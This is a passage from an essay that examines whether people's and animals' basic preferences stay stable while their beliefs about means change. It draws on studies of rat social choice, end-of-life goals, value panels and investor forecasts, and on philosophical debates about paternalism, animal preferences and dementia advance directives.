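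Company also affected how the rats' desire for the drug changed over time. When the researchers simply took methamphetamine away, the rats pressed the drug lever more after 15 days than on the first day. Males went from about 15 presses in half an hour to about 35. Males that had given up the drug for company pressed about 20 times on both days. The first group's desire seems to have grown because time passed, rather than because of anything the rats had learned.

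Rats chose company less reliably when the companion came after a delay or when they were punished for choosing it. In a later experiment with cocaine, summarised in NIDA's *Hot Off the Press* (2021), rats began to differ from one another when company was delayed or took more effort to get. A rat that chooses immediate cocaine over a delayed companion may still want company as much as before.

Augier and colleagues found the opposite result with alcohol. In their first experiment, 28 of 32 rats preferred alcohol to meeting a cagemate. In another, the researchers kept the number of presses required for company at two and gradually raised the number required for alcohol. The isolated rats became indifferent only when alcohol required 28 presses, 14 times as many as company. The rats that lived in groups still preferred alcohol at 32 presses, though by then they often chose neither.

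Venniro's team used a different strain of rat and different drugs, so it isn't clear why the results differ. But the alcohol experiment shows that a choice between two things can be misleading. When alcohol wasn't available, isolated rats pressed about 31 times per session for company and group-housed rats about 14. When they had to choose between company and alcohol, both groups chose alcohol about 96% of the time. From the choices alone, a researcher would conclude that isolation had no effect on how much the rats wanted company.

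More generally, Franks argues that an animal can choose only among the options a researcher thinks of offering. Anything left out in effect gets a value of zero. In Augier and colleagues' first experiment, a meeting lasted between 15 and 45 seconds, while Liu and colleagues' mice took up to an hour to satisfy their need for company. The rats couldn't work for a lasting companion, so doing little work for a brief meeting doesn't show that they place a low value on living with others.

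Researchers can also misunderstand what the animal is choosing. Franks notes that animals sometimes choose food they don't like, apparently because they value having control or learning about their options. A rat that presses a lever to open a door might likewise enjoy controlling the door. The experimenter could check by having the same lever open a door to an empty room. But tests that make an animal work for access always involve learning and deciding, so they are a poor way to measure how much the animal values either.

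### When time seems short

People's social preferences can change when they learn how much time they have. According to the psychologist Laura Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory, people put more effort into learning things and meeting new people when they see a long future ahead, and prefer to be with people they already love when they think time is short. In this theory, age matters mainly because older people have less time left.

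Fung, Carstensen and Lutz tested this in a 1999 paper, using a question from earlier research. They asked people in the United States and Hong Kong to imagine that they had half an hour free and wanted to spend it with a close relative, a new acquaintance with whom they seemed to have a lot in common, or the author of a book they had just read. Older people tended to choose the relative, while younger people did so less often. But when older people imagined that a medical advance would give them another twenty years of life, their preference for the relative largely disappeared. Younger people who imagined that they were about to move far away on their own also tended to choose the relative.

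Hong Kong's return to China in July 1997 provided a real example of an ending. Two months before the handover, younger people there preferred familiar company, as older people did. A year after it, the two age groups again differed in this preference.

A defender of the robustness claim can argue that these people always wanted close relationships and changed their minds about how to get them. An acquaintance may become a dear friend in twenty years but probably not in two months, so people who expect to die soon may stop pursuing new acquaintances even if they want close relationships as much as ever. The speed of the changes supports this reading, because preferences that appear when people imagine a short future and disappear when they imagine a long one seem to derive from a belief about how much time is left.

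Carstensen's own account is less favourable to the claim, because in it the importance of people's goals changes. A young woman might want to meet the author because she is curious, and it seems that people can want to satisfy their curiosity for its own sake. If she would rather see her brother once she thinks time is short, she may have come to care less about satisfying her curiosity and more about affection. In that case, information would have changed the relative strength of two ends.

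The two accounts make different predictions about pleasures that don't take time to develop. Suppose the author is leaving the country tomorrow, so nobody could become friends with her, but the conversation would be equally interesting however long the listener had to live. If people who expect a short future still choose the relative more often than people who expect a long one, the apple-tree explanation fails. The original question doesn't distinguish between the accounts, because people might choose the author either for an interesting half-hour or for what they could later do with what they learned.

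Even on Carstensen's account, the wish for company could be constant. Participants had to suppose that they wanted to spend the half-hour with someone, so we can't tell from their answers whether they wanted company more or less than before. Carstensen and others have found that older people have smaller social circles mainly because they see fewer acquaintances, while the number of people they feel close to changes much less. That looks more like a steady wish for a few close relationships than a fading wish for company.

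But people may want more than close relationships in general. Baumeister and Leary argue that one relationship can partly replace another, and cite evidence that many of the health risks that follow divorce decline after remarriage. They also describe women in prison who formed substitute families with other prisoners but still went to great lengths to keep in touch with their own children. A mother who wants to see her son wants to be with him in particular, not just to have company. If her attachment to him is fundamental too, a theory that considers only how much company she wants will miss some of the changes that matter most to her.

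### People who prefer to be alone

Many people who avoid company still want it. Baumeister and Leary see shyness this way because shy people, though anxious in company, smile, nod and ask questions more than others do. They seem to stay quiet because they expect rejection. If they came to expect a welcome and then went out more, their beliefs would have changed but not their wish for company.

Others seem content alone for decades. Christopher Knight walked into the woods of Maine in 1986, when he was twenty, and lived there by himself until the police caught him stealing food in 2013. He told the journalist Michael Finkel that he had never been lonely. Baumeister and Leary say their theory would be false if many people could live happy, healthy lives in isolation, but they allow for the occasional "seriously warped individual". This exception is reasonable if such people are rare, but the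 theory would be untestable if the exception covered anyone who was happy alone.

Wanting to be alone much of the time is more common and easier to reconcile with the theory. A woman who is satisfied with seeing one friend a month has a low target for company. If the friend moves away and the woman starts to miss her, she wants company for its own sake, as other people do, but needs less of it. She may also like company but find conversation tiring, and would happily spend every evening reading in the same room as someone who didn't talk.

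If Knight described himself accurately, not everyone wants company. If he enjoyed company before 1986, he later lost a preference that most people keep, and we would need to know whether something he learned put him off other people or he simply stopped wanting to see them.

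## Whether ends change less than views about means in repeated measurements

A full test of the robustness claim would repeatedly measure the same people's basic preferences and their beliefs about how to satisfy them. The closest existing tests are studies in which seriously ill patients say what they want their care to achieve or which treatments they would accept.

### Goals and treatments among the seriously ill

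*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with a total of 5,711 patients, who had illnesses such as advanced cancer, heart failure and kidney failure. In each study, researchers asked patients at least twice about their goals, such as living longer or having less pain, or about more specific preferences, such as whether they would accept a ventilator or would rather die at home. In ten of the studies, more than half the patients changed their answers. Goals were no more stable than the specific preferences.

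If a treatment is a means to a goal, the robustness claim seems to predict that goals will be steadier than treatment preferences. But the reviewers counted any single change as instability, so a man who says six times that he wants to live as long as possible and once that he would rather be comfortable counts the same as a man who changes his mind for good. When a study gave several figures, the reviewers also used the highest. A few studies, however, counted patients who dropped out as unchanged, which would make the patients look too stable.

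The comparison between goals and treatments is also indirect. Ten of the studies measured only goals, fourteen measured only preferences about treatment or place of death, and one measured both goals and treatments. Differences between studies in illness or in the number of interviews could therefore hide a difference in stability. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap in research on older people. More than half of the measurements in the 39 studies it analysed concerned treatment preferences, and only four concerned general goals. Six studies measured more than one type of preference.

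Only one study in the review by Murali and colleagues measured both goals and treatment preferences. It followed heart patients deciding whether to have a mechanical pump. Those who changed their goals were more likely to change their minds about the pump. We would expect this if they wanted the pump in order to live longer, but a bad day could have affected both answers.

A patient's goal may change lastingly while her deeper ends stay the same. Imagine a woman with cancer who would accept a month of nausea from chemotherapy in exchange for at least three extra months of life. In January her doctor expects the treatment to give her six more months, and she says her goal is to extend her life. In June he expects it to give her only one, and she says her goal is to be comfortable. Throughout, she wants both time and comfort and would trade one for the other at the same rate. Researchers who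 ask patients to choose between "extending life" and "living comfortably" are asking for a compromise between two ends, and the best compromise depends on what medicine can do.

### How mistakes imitate change

Patients can also appear to change their goals when they haven't. Suppose every patient's goal is permanent, but each time he is asked, he has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer because he is tired or misreads the question. If a researcher asks him twice, there is an 18% chance (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) that exactly one answer is wrong and his goal seems to have changed. If she asks seven times, the most in any of the studies, the chance that he answers correctly every time is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Ignoring the tiny chance that a patient gives the same wrong answer all seven times, the other 52% or so will appear to have changed their goals.

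In this example, each extra interview adds about seven percentage points to the proportion of patients who seem to change. Murali and colleagues also found an increase of about seven points per interview among the 15 better studies in their review, with a margin of error from two to twelve. Mistakes alone could produce that pattern, but real changes that soon reverse could too, like the swings that Chochinov and colleagues recorded when dying patients rated their will to live twice a day.

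Lasting changes should build up over time, so more patients should change their answers in longer studies, even if researchers ask only twice. Across 15 studies, Murali and colleagues found no clear relationship between the length of a study and the proportion of patients who changed their answers. In one study that asked patients twice in six years, fewer than a quarter changed their goals. These results suggest that much of the instability comes from mistakes and passing moods, although 15 studies are too few to rule out a sizeable effect of time.

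Mistakes in answering can also make ends look less stable than means. A question about goals is often vaguer than one about a ventilator. If patients answer the goals question wrongly 15% of the time and the ventilator question wrongly 5% of the time, about 26% will seem to change their goals between two interviews and about 10% will seem to change their minds about the ventilator, even though nobody has done either. To compare the two fairly, researchers need to know how often people answer each question differently when they have had no time to change their minds.

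### What patients believe about their prognosis

If the robustness claim is right, patients who misunderstand their illness should be more likely to change their choices, because they have more to learn. Three of the four studies that examined this found that patients with a less accurate understanding of their prognosis were more likely to change their minds about where they wanted to die or about life-prolonging treatment.

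However, one of these studies, of heart failure patients in Singapore, found that patients who misunderstood their prognosis tended to move towards aggressive treatment. If they had been learning how ill they were, we might have expected more of them to move towards comfort. Perhaps they became sicker while still believing that doctors could cure them, and so grew more willing to accept drastic treatment. Their beliefs would then have guided their choices, as the claim says, but the change would have been prompted by a new symptom rather than a corrected belief. To test the claim more directly, researchers would have to record each patient's understanding at every interview and see whether choices changed when understanding did.

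Mood was also linked to changes in patients' goals. In one study, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to move from wanting a longer life to wanting a better one, and in another, depression was associated with changes in goals. Hopeless patients may expect less from treatment or care less about living, but we can't tell from either study which explanation is right.

### Repeated choices about kidneys

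Healthy people change their answers even when their circumstances stay the same and they learn nothing new about the question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the patient's number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and likely gain in years of life. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the cases came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered each time.

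On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. If someone gives her usual answer 80% of the time, two of her answers to the same case will differ about a third of the time. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features were more evenly balanced.

People can change their choices between measurements while their values stay the same, especially when the options are close. A woman choosing which of two patients gets a kidney is unlikely to change her mind through a moment's inattention if one patient scores 80 by her values and the other 20. If the scores are 51 and 50, almost anything could change her choice, even if she cares exactly as much as before about children, waiting times and years of life.

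But some people's values may really have changed. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Some people came to rely more heavily on the feature they already considered most important. They might have thought it through and settled on what they cared about, or they might have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

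### Risk preference depends on the measure

Economists usually treat willingness to take risks as part of what a person wants, separate from what she believes about the odds. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled repeated measurements of this willingness from 579,114 people. Depending on the measure, people rated their willingness to take risks, reported how often they did risky things such as drinking, or completed a task such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst.

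They estimated each type of measure's reliability, the proportion of the differences between people's scores that is not due to random error.

| Type of measure | Average reliability |
|---|---|
| Rating one's own willingness to take risks | 0.61 |
| Reporting how often one takes them | 0.60 |
| Choosing in a task | 0.25 |

With a reliability of 0.25, three quarters of the variance in people's scores is random error. If everyone took the lottery test again the next day, the two sets of scores would correlate at only about 0.25, even if nobody's attitude to risk had changed. A researcher who had only those scores might conclude that people's preferences are unstable.

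A highly reliable score may not measure a preference. Reports of smoking had a reliability of 0.91, but people may keep smoking because of addiction or habit, just as Adams's heavily trained rats kept pressing for pellets they had come to dislike. The correlations between the three types of measure were also only around 0.1 or lower, so you can't predict much about which lottery a woman will choose from her describing herself as cautious. Bagaïni and colleagues found that poor reliability explained little of this disagreement between measures. The measures may be measuring different things, in which case "risk preference" has no single degree of stability.

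### Personal values over years

Psychologists who study personal values ask about broader ends, such as security, tradition, pleasure and caring for others. Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies that measured values before and after events such as emigration, education, war or the birth of a child, or that measured them again after some time had passed. The average change was about a third of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small. Results varied so much between studies that Pop and David put little weight on this average.

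The figure is also hard to interpret. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's standard model of values, some values conflict, so people who put more weight on power and achievement tend to put less on the welfare of others. Yet Pop and David report positive effects of similar size for all four groups of values, including those that conflict. Values can't all move up a person's list of priorities at once, so the figures probably measure the size of the changes, not their direction. If so, random measurement errors would not cancel out, and the average would be positive even if nobody's values had changed.

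Life events don't clearly explain the changes either. The passage of time had a larger effect than education on three of the four groups of values, and an equal effect on the fourth. War and terrorism had the largest effect, 0.94 of a standard deviation on security, tradition and conformity, but this estimate comes from only three samples, and its reported standard error can't be right.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed the values of 1,599 Dutch people seven times over twelve years. Scores on the same value had an average correlation of 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 between the first survey and the last.

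Most of the apparent change between neighbouring surveys seems to have been error or temporary fluctuation. If lasting change alone had lowered the correlation between them to 0.53, and people went on changing at the same rate, the correlation after six such intervals would be 0.53⁶, or about 0.02. The actual figure was 0.44. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 roughly removes the effect of error and temporary fluctuation, and gives 0.83. On this estimate, people who valued something more than others did in 2008 mostly still did so in 2020.

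### Rankings and amounts

A high correlation shows that people have kept their places relative to one another, but not that any of them wants a thing as much as before. Suppose three people rate how much they want company, and again ten years later. The last two columns show two possible results.

| Person | First rating | Later, if everyone wants it less | Later, if the order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
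| Ana | 90 | 60 | 88 |
| Ben | 89 | 59 | 89 |
| Carla | 88 | 58 | 90 |

If three people's ratings of how much they want company all fall by 30 points, the correlation between the two measurements is still a perfect 1. If their order reverses, the correlation can be −1 even though nobody's rating has moved by more than two points. The robustness claim is about change within each person, so the 30-point fall would count against it and the reversal would not.

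*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) measured 20 values in 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. Most values were more stable among people who considered them important. For wealth and material power, the correlation between the two measurements was 0.92 around the 80th percentile of importance but 0.25 around the 20th. If basic preferences are the ones people care about most, this gives some support to the claim that they are robust.

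The exceptions were security and benevolence, which includes caring for the people one is close to. These are probably the values on the list closest to the preferences for survival, an unharmed body and company. The overall correlation for personal security was only 0.46. Lake and colleagues suggest that social norms lead people to act on these values whether or not they personally care about them. But security and benevolence were also the most important values in the sample. If almost everyone rates security highly, the differences between people are small, and minor errors can change how people rank, as they did for Ana, Ben and Carla. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence that anyone stopped wanting to be safe.

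Leijen and colleagues also looked at how each person ranked their own priorities. The correlation between a person's rankings in 2008 and 2020 averaged 0.61. It was 0.48 among Millennials, the youngest group, and 0.64 among Baby Boomers. These figures bear more directly on the robustness claim, but they overstate how constant people are, because most people put kindness near the top and power near the bottom, so even two strangers' rankings would be somewhat alike.

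On average, Millennials came to rate excitement and power as less important and security as more important. Older groups' averages changed less, and the oldest group's hardly changed. An average can stay steady while individuals change in opposite directions, but the steady averages and the correlations together suggest that most older adults' values changed little.

### The end-of-history illusion

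People's confidence that their values will last is poor evidence that they will. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personalities, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. Quoidbach and his colleagues called this the end-of-history illusion, because people seem to think they have recently become the person they will remain.

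The illusion can cost people money. People said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others would pay only $80 for a concert that week by their favourite band from ten years earlier.

Some of the gap may come from memory, since people might exaggerate how much they have changed. Liking a band is also much less basic than wanting to stay alive. But the studies covered values as well as tastes, and a woman who says she will always want a large circle of friends is making the same kind of prediction as the concert-goers. To find out whether she is right, researchers have to ask her again later.

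### Beliefs that don't change

Investors' stock market forecasts are a good test of how persistent beliefs about means are, because they are beliefs about how to make money and investors get new evidence from the market every day.

Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, repeatedly surveyed clients of the investment company Vanguard and compared their answers with what they owned. Lasting differences between investors accounted for about 48% of the variation in their forecasts of the next year's return on stocks. Changes over time that all investors shared accounted for only 5%. The rest came from individual changes of mind and error. Investors who were more optimistic than others mostly stayed that way, and age, sex and wealth explained little of the differences between investors.

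The investors' stock holdings were steadier still. Lasting differences between investors accounted for 87% of the variation in the share of their money in stocks. A change in an investor's forecast did not make her more likely to trade, but when she did trade, she tended to buy if she had become more optimistic and sell if she had become less so. Taxes, default options and inattention seem to have kept people from acting on their beliefs, so many changes in belief would not have shown up in their choices.

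Survey panels suggest that people's opinions on many other subjects are also persistent. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two models of how people answer the same question year after year:

Active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influences

Settled dispositions: answer now = fixed baseline + temporary influences

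One of their examples is the statement that a working mother can have just as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who doesn't work. Suppose a man agrees with it in 2006 and disagrees in 2008. If he has updated his view, his 2008 answer should predict his 2010 answer better than his 2006 answer does, but if he has a fixed baseline, the two earlier answers should predict it equally well.

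Kiley and Vaisey applied this reasoning to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Most changes looked like temporary shifts or measurement error. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people and in public behaviour such as going to church. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), Vaisey and Kiley extended the analysis to more than 500 questions and found stronger evidence for settled dispositions.

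The statement about working mothers is partly a belief about means, since it concerns whether a woman can have both a job and a close family. Many of the other questions are about political attitudes or habits, so the results don't give a separate figure for beliefs about means. The surveys may also have been too short to catch slow or rare changes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) makes this objection to the view that adults seldom change, and points to evidence that attitudes and values shift after major life transitions.

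### Comparing ends and beliefs

Ends, measured as personal values, don't look much steadier than beliefs, measured as investors' forecasts. The share of variation due to lasting differences between people was 0.48 for the forecasts, and the correlation between consecutive Dutch surveys of values was 0.53. These figures are comparable if errors are random and people don't change, because the correlation between two surveys is then about the same as that share. The people, questions and intervals differed too much to draw a conclusion from such a small gap.

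But both correlations measure differences between people, so they may not show a change that everyone makes together. When the stock market crashed in March 2020, the investors' average forecast fell by more than four percentage points, even though the optimists mostly remained more optimistic than the pessimists. The average values of older Dutch adults, by contrast, barely changed in twelve years. These averages fit the robustness claim better than the correlations do.

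The contrast would be more convincing if the same people had answered both sets of questions after the same event. Values can also shift in a crisis, and Lake and colleagues cite research that found such shifts during the COVID-19 pandemic. Someone who comes to rate security more highly in a pandemic may care more about safety, or may only think she is now in danger.

Researchers could separate changes in preference from changes in belief by asking the same people, before and after an outbreak, how likely they think they are to fall ill and how much they would pay to avoid a stated risk of illness, such as one in a hundred. If only the first answer changed, the news would have changed their belief about the risk. If they also became willing to pay more to avoid the same stated risk, they might value safety more than before, provided they had not also come to think the illness was worse. Asking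 both questions again a few minutes later would show how much of either change was measurement error.

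## What the claim would justify in the treatment of other beings

Someone who accepts the robustness claim might conclude that if a being's basic preferences are stable and its beliefs about how to satisfy them are mistaken, others should serve the preferences and set the beliefs aside. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give an example of mistaken belief. Ahmed prefers to leave home at 6 because he thinks he has to in order to catch the 7 p.m. train. Leaving at 6.30 would be early enough, and he would rather have the extra half-hour at home, so it would be odd to say that leaving at 6 is better for him.

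Ahmed's wish to catch the train isn't basic, but it only has to last until seven o'clock. Persistence matters more when help takes effect much later. Parents who save money for a newborn daughter can't ask what she will want at twenty, but they can be fairly sure that she will want to be alive, unhurt and among friends.

### Manifest and true preferences

The economist John Harsanyi defends a similar way of deciding what is good for people in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. In earlier work he had called the preferences a person's behaviour shows her "manifest" preferences, which may rest on false beliefs or careless reasoning. Her "true" preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and was in a good state of mind for choosing. He later called these "informed preferences". In his example, Ron has pneumonia and his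 informed preference is for medicine A, but he asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better.

Philosophers call preferences corrected in this way idealised. Greaves and Lederman note that some theorists hold a person's fundamental values fixed when making the correction, while others let them change if full information would change them. The girl who wants to be a concert pianist for its own sake would rather teach if she knew what a pianist's life was like. An aunt who wants to satisfy the girl's idealised preferences should pay for her to train as a performer if her fundamental values are held fixed, but help her become a teacher if they can change. The two methods would always give the same result if no information could change a fundamental preference. Some information apparently can, so the aunt has to choose between them.

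Knowing what someone basically wants is also not enough to decide for her. Harsanyi thinks people have much the same basic desires, including those for health, security, close relationships and control over their own lives, but give them different priorities. A surgeon might know that a patient with an infected limb wants both to live and to keep the limb. He can correct her estimate of the risk, but has to learn from her how much the limb matters to her.

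Setting beliefs aside can also do harm when a means has become an end. Harsanyi describes an engineering student who learns mathematics because it is useful and then comes to enjoy it for its own sake. A tutor who remembered only the original purpose might give him software that did the calculations and tell him he could stop studying mathematics.

### When others decide what is basic

Harsanyi suggests two ways to find out someone's informed preferences. We can start from her existing preferences and work out which option best satisfies them, as a doctor could for Ron, who wants to get well. Or we can look at what well-informed people value. If most of them get a lot of satisfaction from something that doesn't interest her, he thinks it reasonable to assume that she would value it too if she knew more, unless a special disability would prevent her from enjoying it.

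The second method gives a poor account of Christopher Knight, the Maine hermit who said he was never lonely. Because most people who know what friendship is like value it, a social worker using this method would conclude that Knight either didn't know what he was missing or had something wrong with him. The method rules out the possibility that he understood friendship well and didn't want it.

The first method allows paternalism too, because someone has to decide which preferences are basic and which beliefs are wrong. Suppose a woman refuses a blood transfusion because she believes that accepting it would cost her eternal life. Her doctor thinks there is no eternal life. He concludes that she wants to go on living and is mistaken about how to do it, so a transfusion would satisfy her informed preference, although she thinks he is the one who is mistaken.

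Harsanyi accepts that such disagreements will arise. An observer can correct someone else's beliefs only by using the best information he has, which may contain errors. The woman, too, has only her own information, so when she works out her informed preferences, she will find that they are exactly the preferences she already has.

As a safeguard, he separates what is good for people from what others may do about it. He would allow force only to prevent "utterly intolerable damage" to the person or serious damage to innocent bystanders. In other cases we may refuse to help people harm themselves but may not stop them. For example, we may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink, but we may not drag him out of the bar. This rule would forbid Ahmed's friends from locking him in until 6.30. It less clearly protects the woman who refuses blood, since her doctor may well consider death intolerable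 damage.

She has better protection if control over her own body is among her basic preferences. The doctor would then frustrate one basic preference to satisfy another. He couldn't justify this by saying her beliefs about eternal life are false, because her wish to decide for herself doesn't depend on them. He would have to show that she wants to live more than she wants to decide, and her refusal is evidence that she doesn't.

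Correcting someone's beliefs is usually better than setting them aside. Ahmed's friend can tell him how long the journey takes.

### What we can infer from an animal's choices

Nobody can explain to a lame chicken what is wrong with her leg, but the lame birds in Danbury's experiment could still choose the feed with the painkiller because they only had to learn that they felt better after eating feed of a certain colour. Suppose a farmer has a better painkiller that he must inject, and his birds struggle when he picks them up. Whether their preferences support the injection depends on what a preference is.

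If a preference is a disposition to choose, the farmer has no evidence that the birds prefer the injection, because they are disposed to choose the coloured feed and run away from the needle. He would first have to show that they have a more general disposition to choose whatever relieves their pain. If a preference is instead a felt desire, such as an urge to get away from something painful, their choice of feed is good evidence that they want relief. The injection would provide it, although they would also briefly want to escape the needle. A preference might also be a judgement that one thing is better than another, and chickens may not make such judgements.

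Some animals seem to come closer to judging. Rats and pigs can learn to press a lever when they feel anxious, and seem to press it again when something different makes them anxious. This suggests they recognise anxiety as the same kind of feeling whatever its cause. It doesn't show that they have a general idea of things being bad, which would also have to cover hunger and pain. But finding something unpleasant may already be a simple way of judging it bad, in which case any animal that suffers makes such judgements.

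Felt desires are the most useful of the three for deciding how to treat animals, because an animal can have them without understanding what would satisfy them. Dispositions to choose are easier to observe but seem to matter less in themselves. People with locked-in syndrome can carry out very few choices, yet their lives can matter to them as much as anyone's. It is hard to see how stopping a being from carrying out its plans would harm it if nothing felt good or bad to it and it never thought one outcome better than another.

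*Use preferences and agency for ethics, not sentience* defends choice as the standard because we can measure it, but acknowledges that choices tell us little about how strong a preference is. One animal may love bananas while another is lukewarm about them. If each likes apples 10% less, both will choose bananas. An experimenter could make them work for the fruit to compare how much they want it, but the comparison would be fair only if the work was equally unpleasant for both.

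The farmer only needs to assume that a chicken's leg will hurt tomorrow and that the chicken will then want the pain to stop, whether or not she has a lasting preference for a healthy leg.

### Margo's former values

The philosophical debate about dementia concerns people who once had considered views about how they wanted to live and have since lost them. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) retells the story of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no obvious order and seemed unable to remember names. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

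In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she signed it because she valued her independence above everything, and she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

Dworkin thought that Margo's doctors should follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests, which are interests in enjoying things, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good by her own considered judgement. Margo still enjoys painting, but she can no longer judge her life as a whole. Dworkin concluded that her earlier judgement still applies, and that letting her die would respect her autonomy and be best for her.

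The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser held that a patient's interests depend on her present capacities. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) quotes her as saying that dignity, privacy and bodily integrity are arguably integral to the well-being of an average competent person in our culture, but that it is "nonsense" to claim they affect the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairments. If she is right, Margo's former love of independence is no reason to withhold antibiotics from her now.

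The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska replied to Dworkin that many people with dementia can still value things, even if they need help to act on their values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a patient who no longer cares about independence but still values her family ties. Dworkin would follow her earlier wishes because she can't run her own life, while Jaworska would follow her present values and have other people help her act on them.

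Dworkin's supporters could answer that the disease produced these values, and that we wouldn't treat what someone said under a hallucinogenic drug as her real view. Carter considers this reply but rejects the idea that a person's authentic values must fit into one coherent life story, since illness and bad luck disrupt most people's stories. Carter thinks that someone like Margo authentically prefers to be treated in simple cases, where the treatment is painless and would save her life.

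Franklin-Hall proposes considering each lost value separately. If a person can still understand why she used to hold a value but no longer holds it, she has changed her mind, and the old value stops counting. If she can no longer understand it, she hasn't rejected it, and it remains her last real judgment. One of his examples is Mr Amato, who lives contentedly in a care home and used to care deeply about privacy but now walks around half undressed. If he can't understand what privacy once meant to him, his former view still bears on what is good for him, alongside the friendships he enjoys now.

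On this account, both Margo's former independence and her present pleasures could matter, but the account doesn't determine how much weight each should get. The order of events also matters. Suppose one woman stops caring about independence a month before she loses the ability to understand it, and another stops caring at the same moment she loses that ability. Independence still counts for the second woman but not for the first, although their lives may now be the same.

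### Whether her basic preferences survived

Margo might have signed the document because she thought that people with dementia were always miserable. Her refusal would then have been a derived preference based on a mistake, and the robustness claim would support giving her the antibiotics. Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, excludes this possibility by inventing a patient called Rupina, who knew that some people with dementia are content but disliked the thought of her life ending in dementia. Rupina now enjoys her life and has told her carers that she is afraid of dying. Hawkins argues that antibiotics would be best for her because past desires don't determine what is good for someone now. But Hawkins leaves open whether respect for Rupina's earlier decision should count for more than what is best for her.

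Rupina's basic preferences seem to have outlasted a project built on them. She has lost her plans for how her life should end but still fears death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the values that remain in dementia are typically a reduced set of the person's earlier ones. However, philosophers chose these examples because the patients are content. Hawkins warns that many people with Alzheimer's are often frightened or anxious. Others become apathetic and stop seeking company.

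Even if Margo's basic preference for living has survived, Dworkin needn't change his mind. Suppose that when she signed the document, this preference had a strength of 40 and her horror of depending on others had a strength of 60, so she refused treatment. Dementia has since removed the horror but left the preference for living at 40, so she now wants treatment. This fits the robustness claim. But she already had the preference for living when she refused treatment, so her doctors can't use its persistence to decide whether the horror she can no longer feel should still count.

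### Whose preferences people would respect

In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues put a similar problem to 1,445 American adults. Participants imagined that they, a close friend or a stranger had Alzheimer's disease and another illness that would be fatal without treatment. In each case, the patient now wanted the opposite of what they had wanted before the dementia. The table shows the percentage who would follow the patient's present preference.

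| Patient | If the patient now wants treatment | If the patient now refuses treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 78% | 64% |
| A close friend | 77% | 63% |
| The participant | 59% | 54% |

Most participants would follow the patient's present preference in every case, but they were less willing to do so for themselves than for a stranger. They were also less likely to think that they would still be their "true self". When the patient now wanted treatment, 75% thought a stranger would still be their true self, and 51% thought they themselves would be. In most conditions, people who thought the patient was still the true self were more likely to follow the patient's present wishes.

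These answers may reflect judgments about whether the patient's life was worth prolonging as well as whose wishes to respect, because Toomey and colleagues described patients who now wanted treatment as generally happy and patients who refused it as generally depressed. Participants may have trusted their own earlier wishes more than a stranger's because nobody in the study was over 51 and people tend to underestimate how much their values will change. A written refusal may also record a passing mood, since many seriously ill patients state different goals from one interview to the next.

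### Whether a preference has to last to count

A woman in labour may want pain relief desperately for an hour and never want it again. Her midwife would be wrong to ignore her on the grounds that the desire won't last. So a preference doesn't have to be robust over time to count morally.

A preference can be robust without giving others the usual reason to help satisfy it. Suppose a cult secretly gives a recruit a drug that makes him want to scrub its floors for the rest of his life, and no fact about the cult or the drug could change his mind. His desire is as robust as a desire can be, but few people would think the best way to help him was to make it easier for him to scrub the floors.

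If satisfying desires is all that matters, we could also benefit people by giving them desires that are easier to satisfy. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a pill that would do this. He supposes that he is married to Sam and devoted to his family, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would painlessly replace these attachments with desires for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and he would satisfy more of his desires over his lifetime. A theory on which we should maximise satisfaction implies that he should take the pill, even if the idea appals him. John Rawls objected that such theories turn us into "bare persons", who would abandon any attachment for a more satisfying life.

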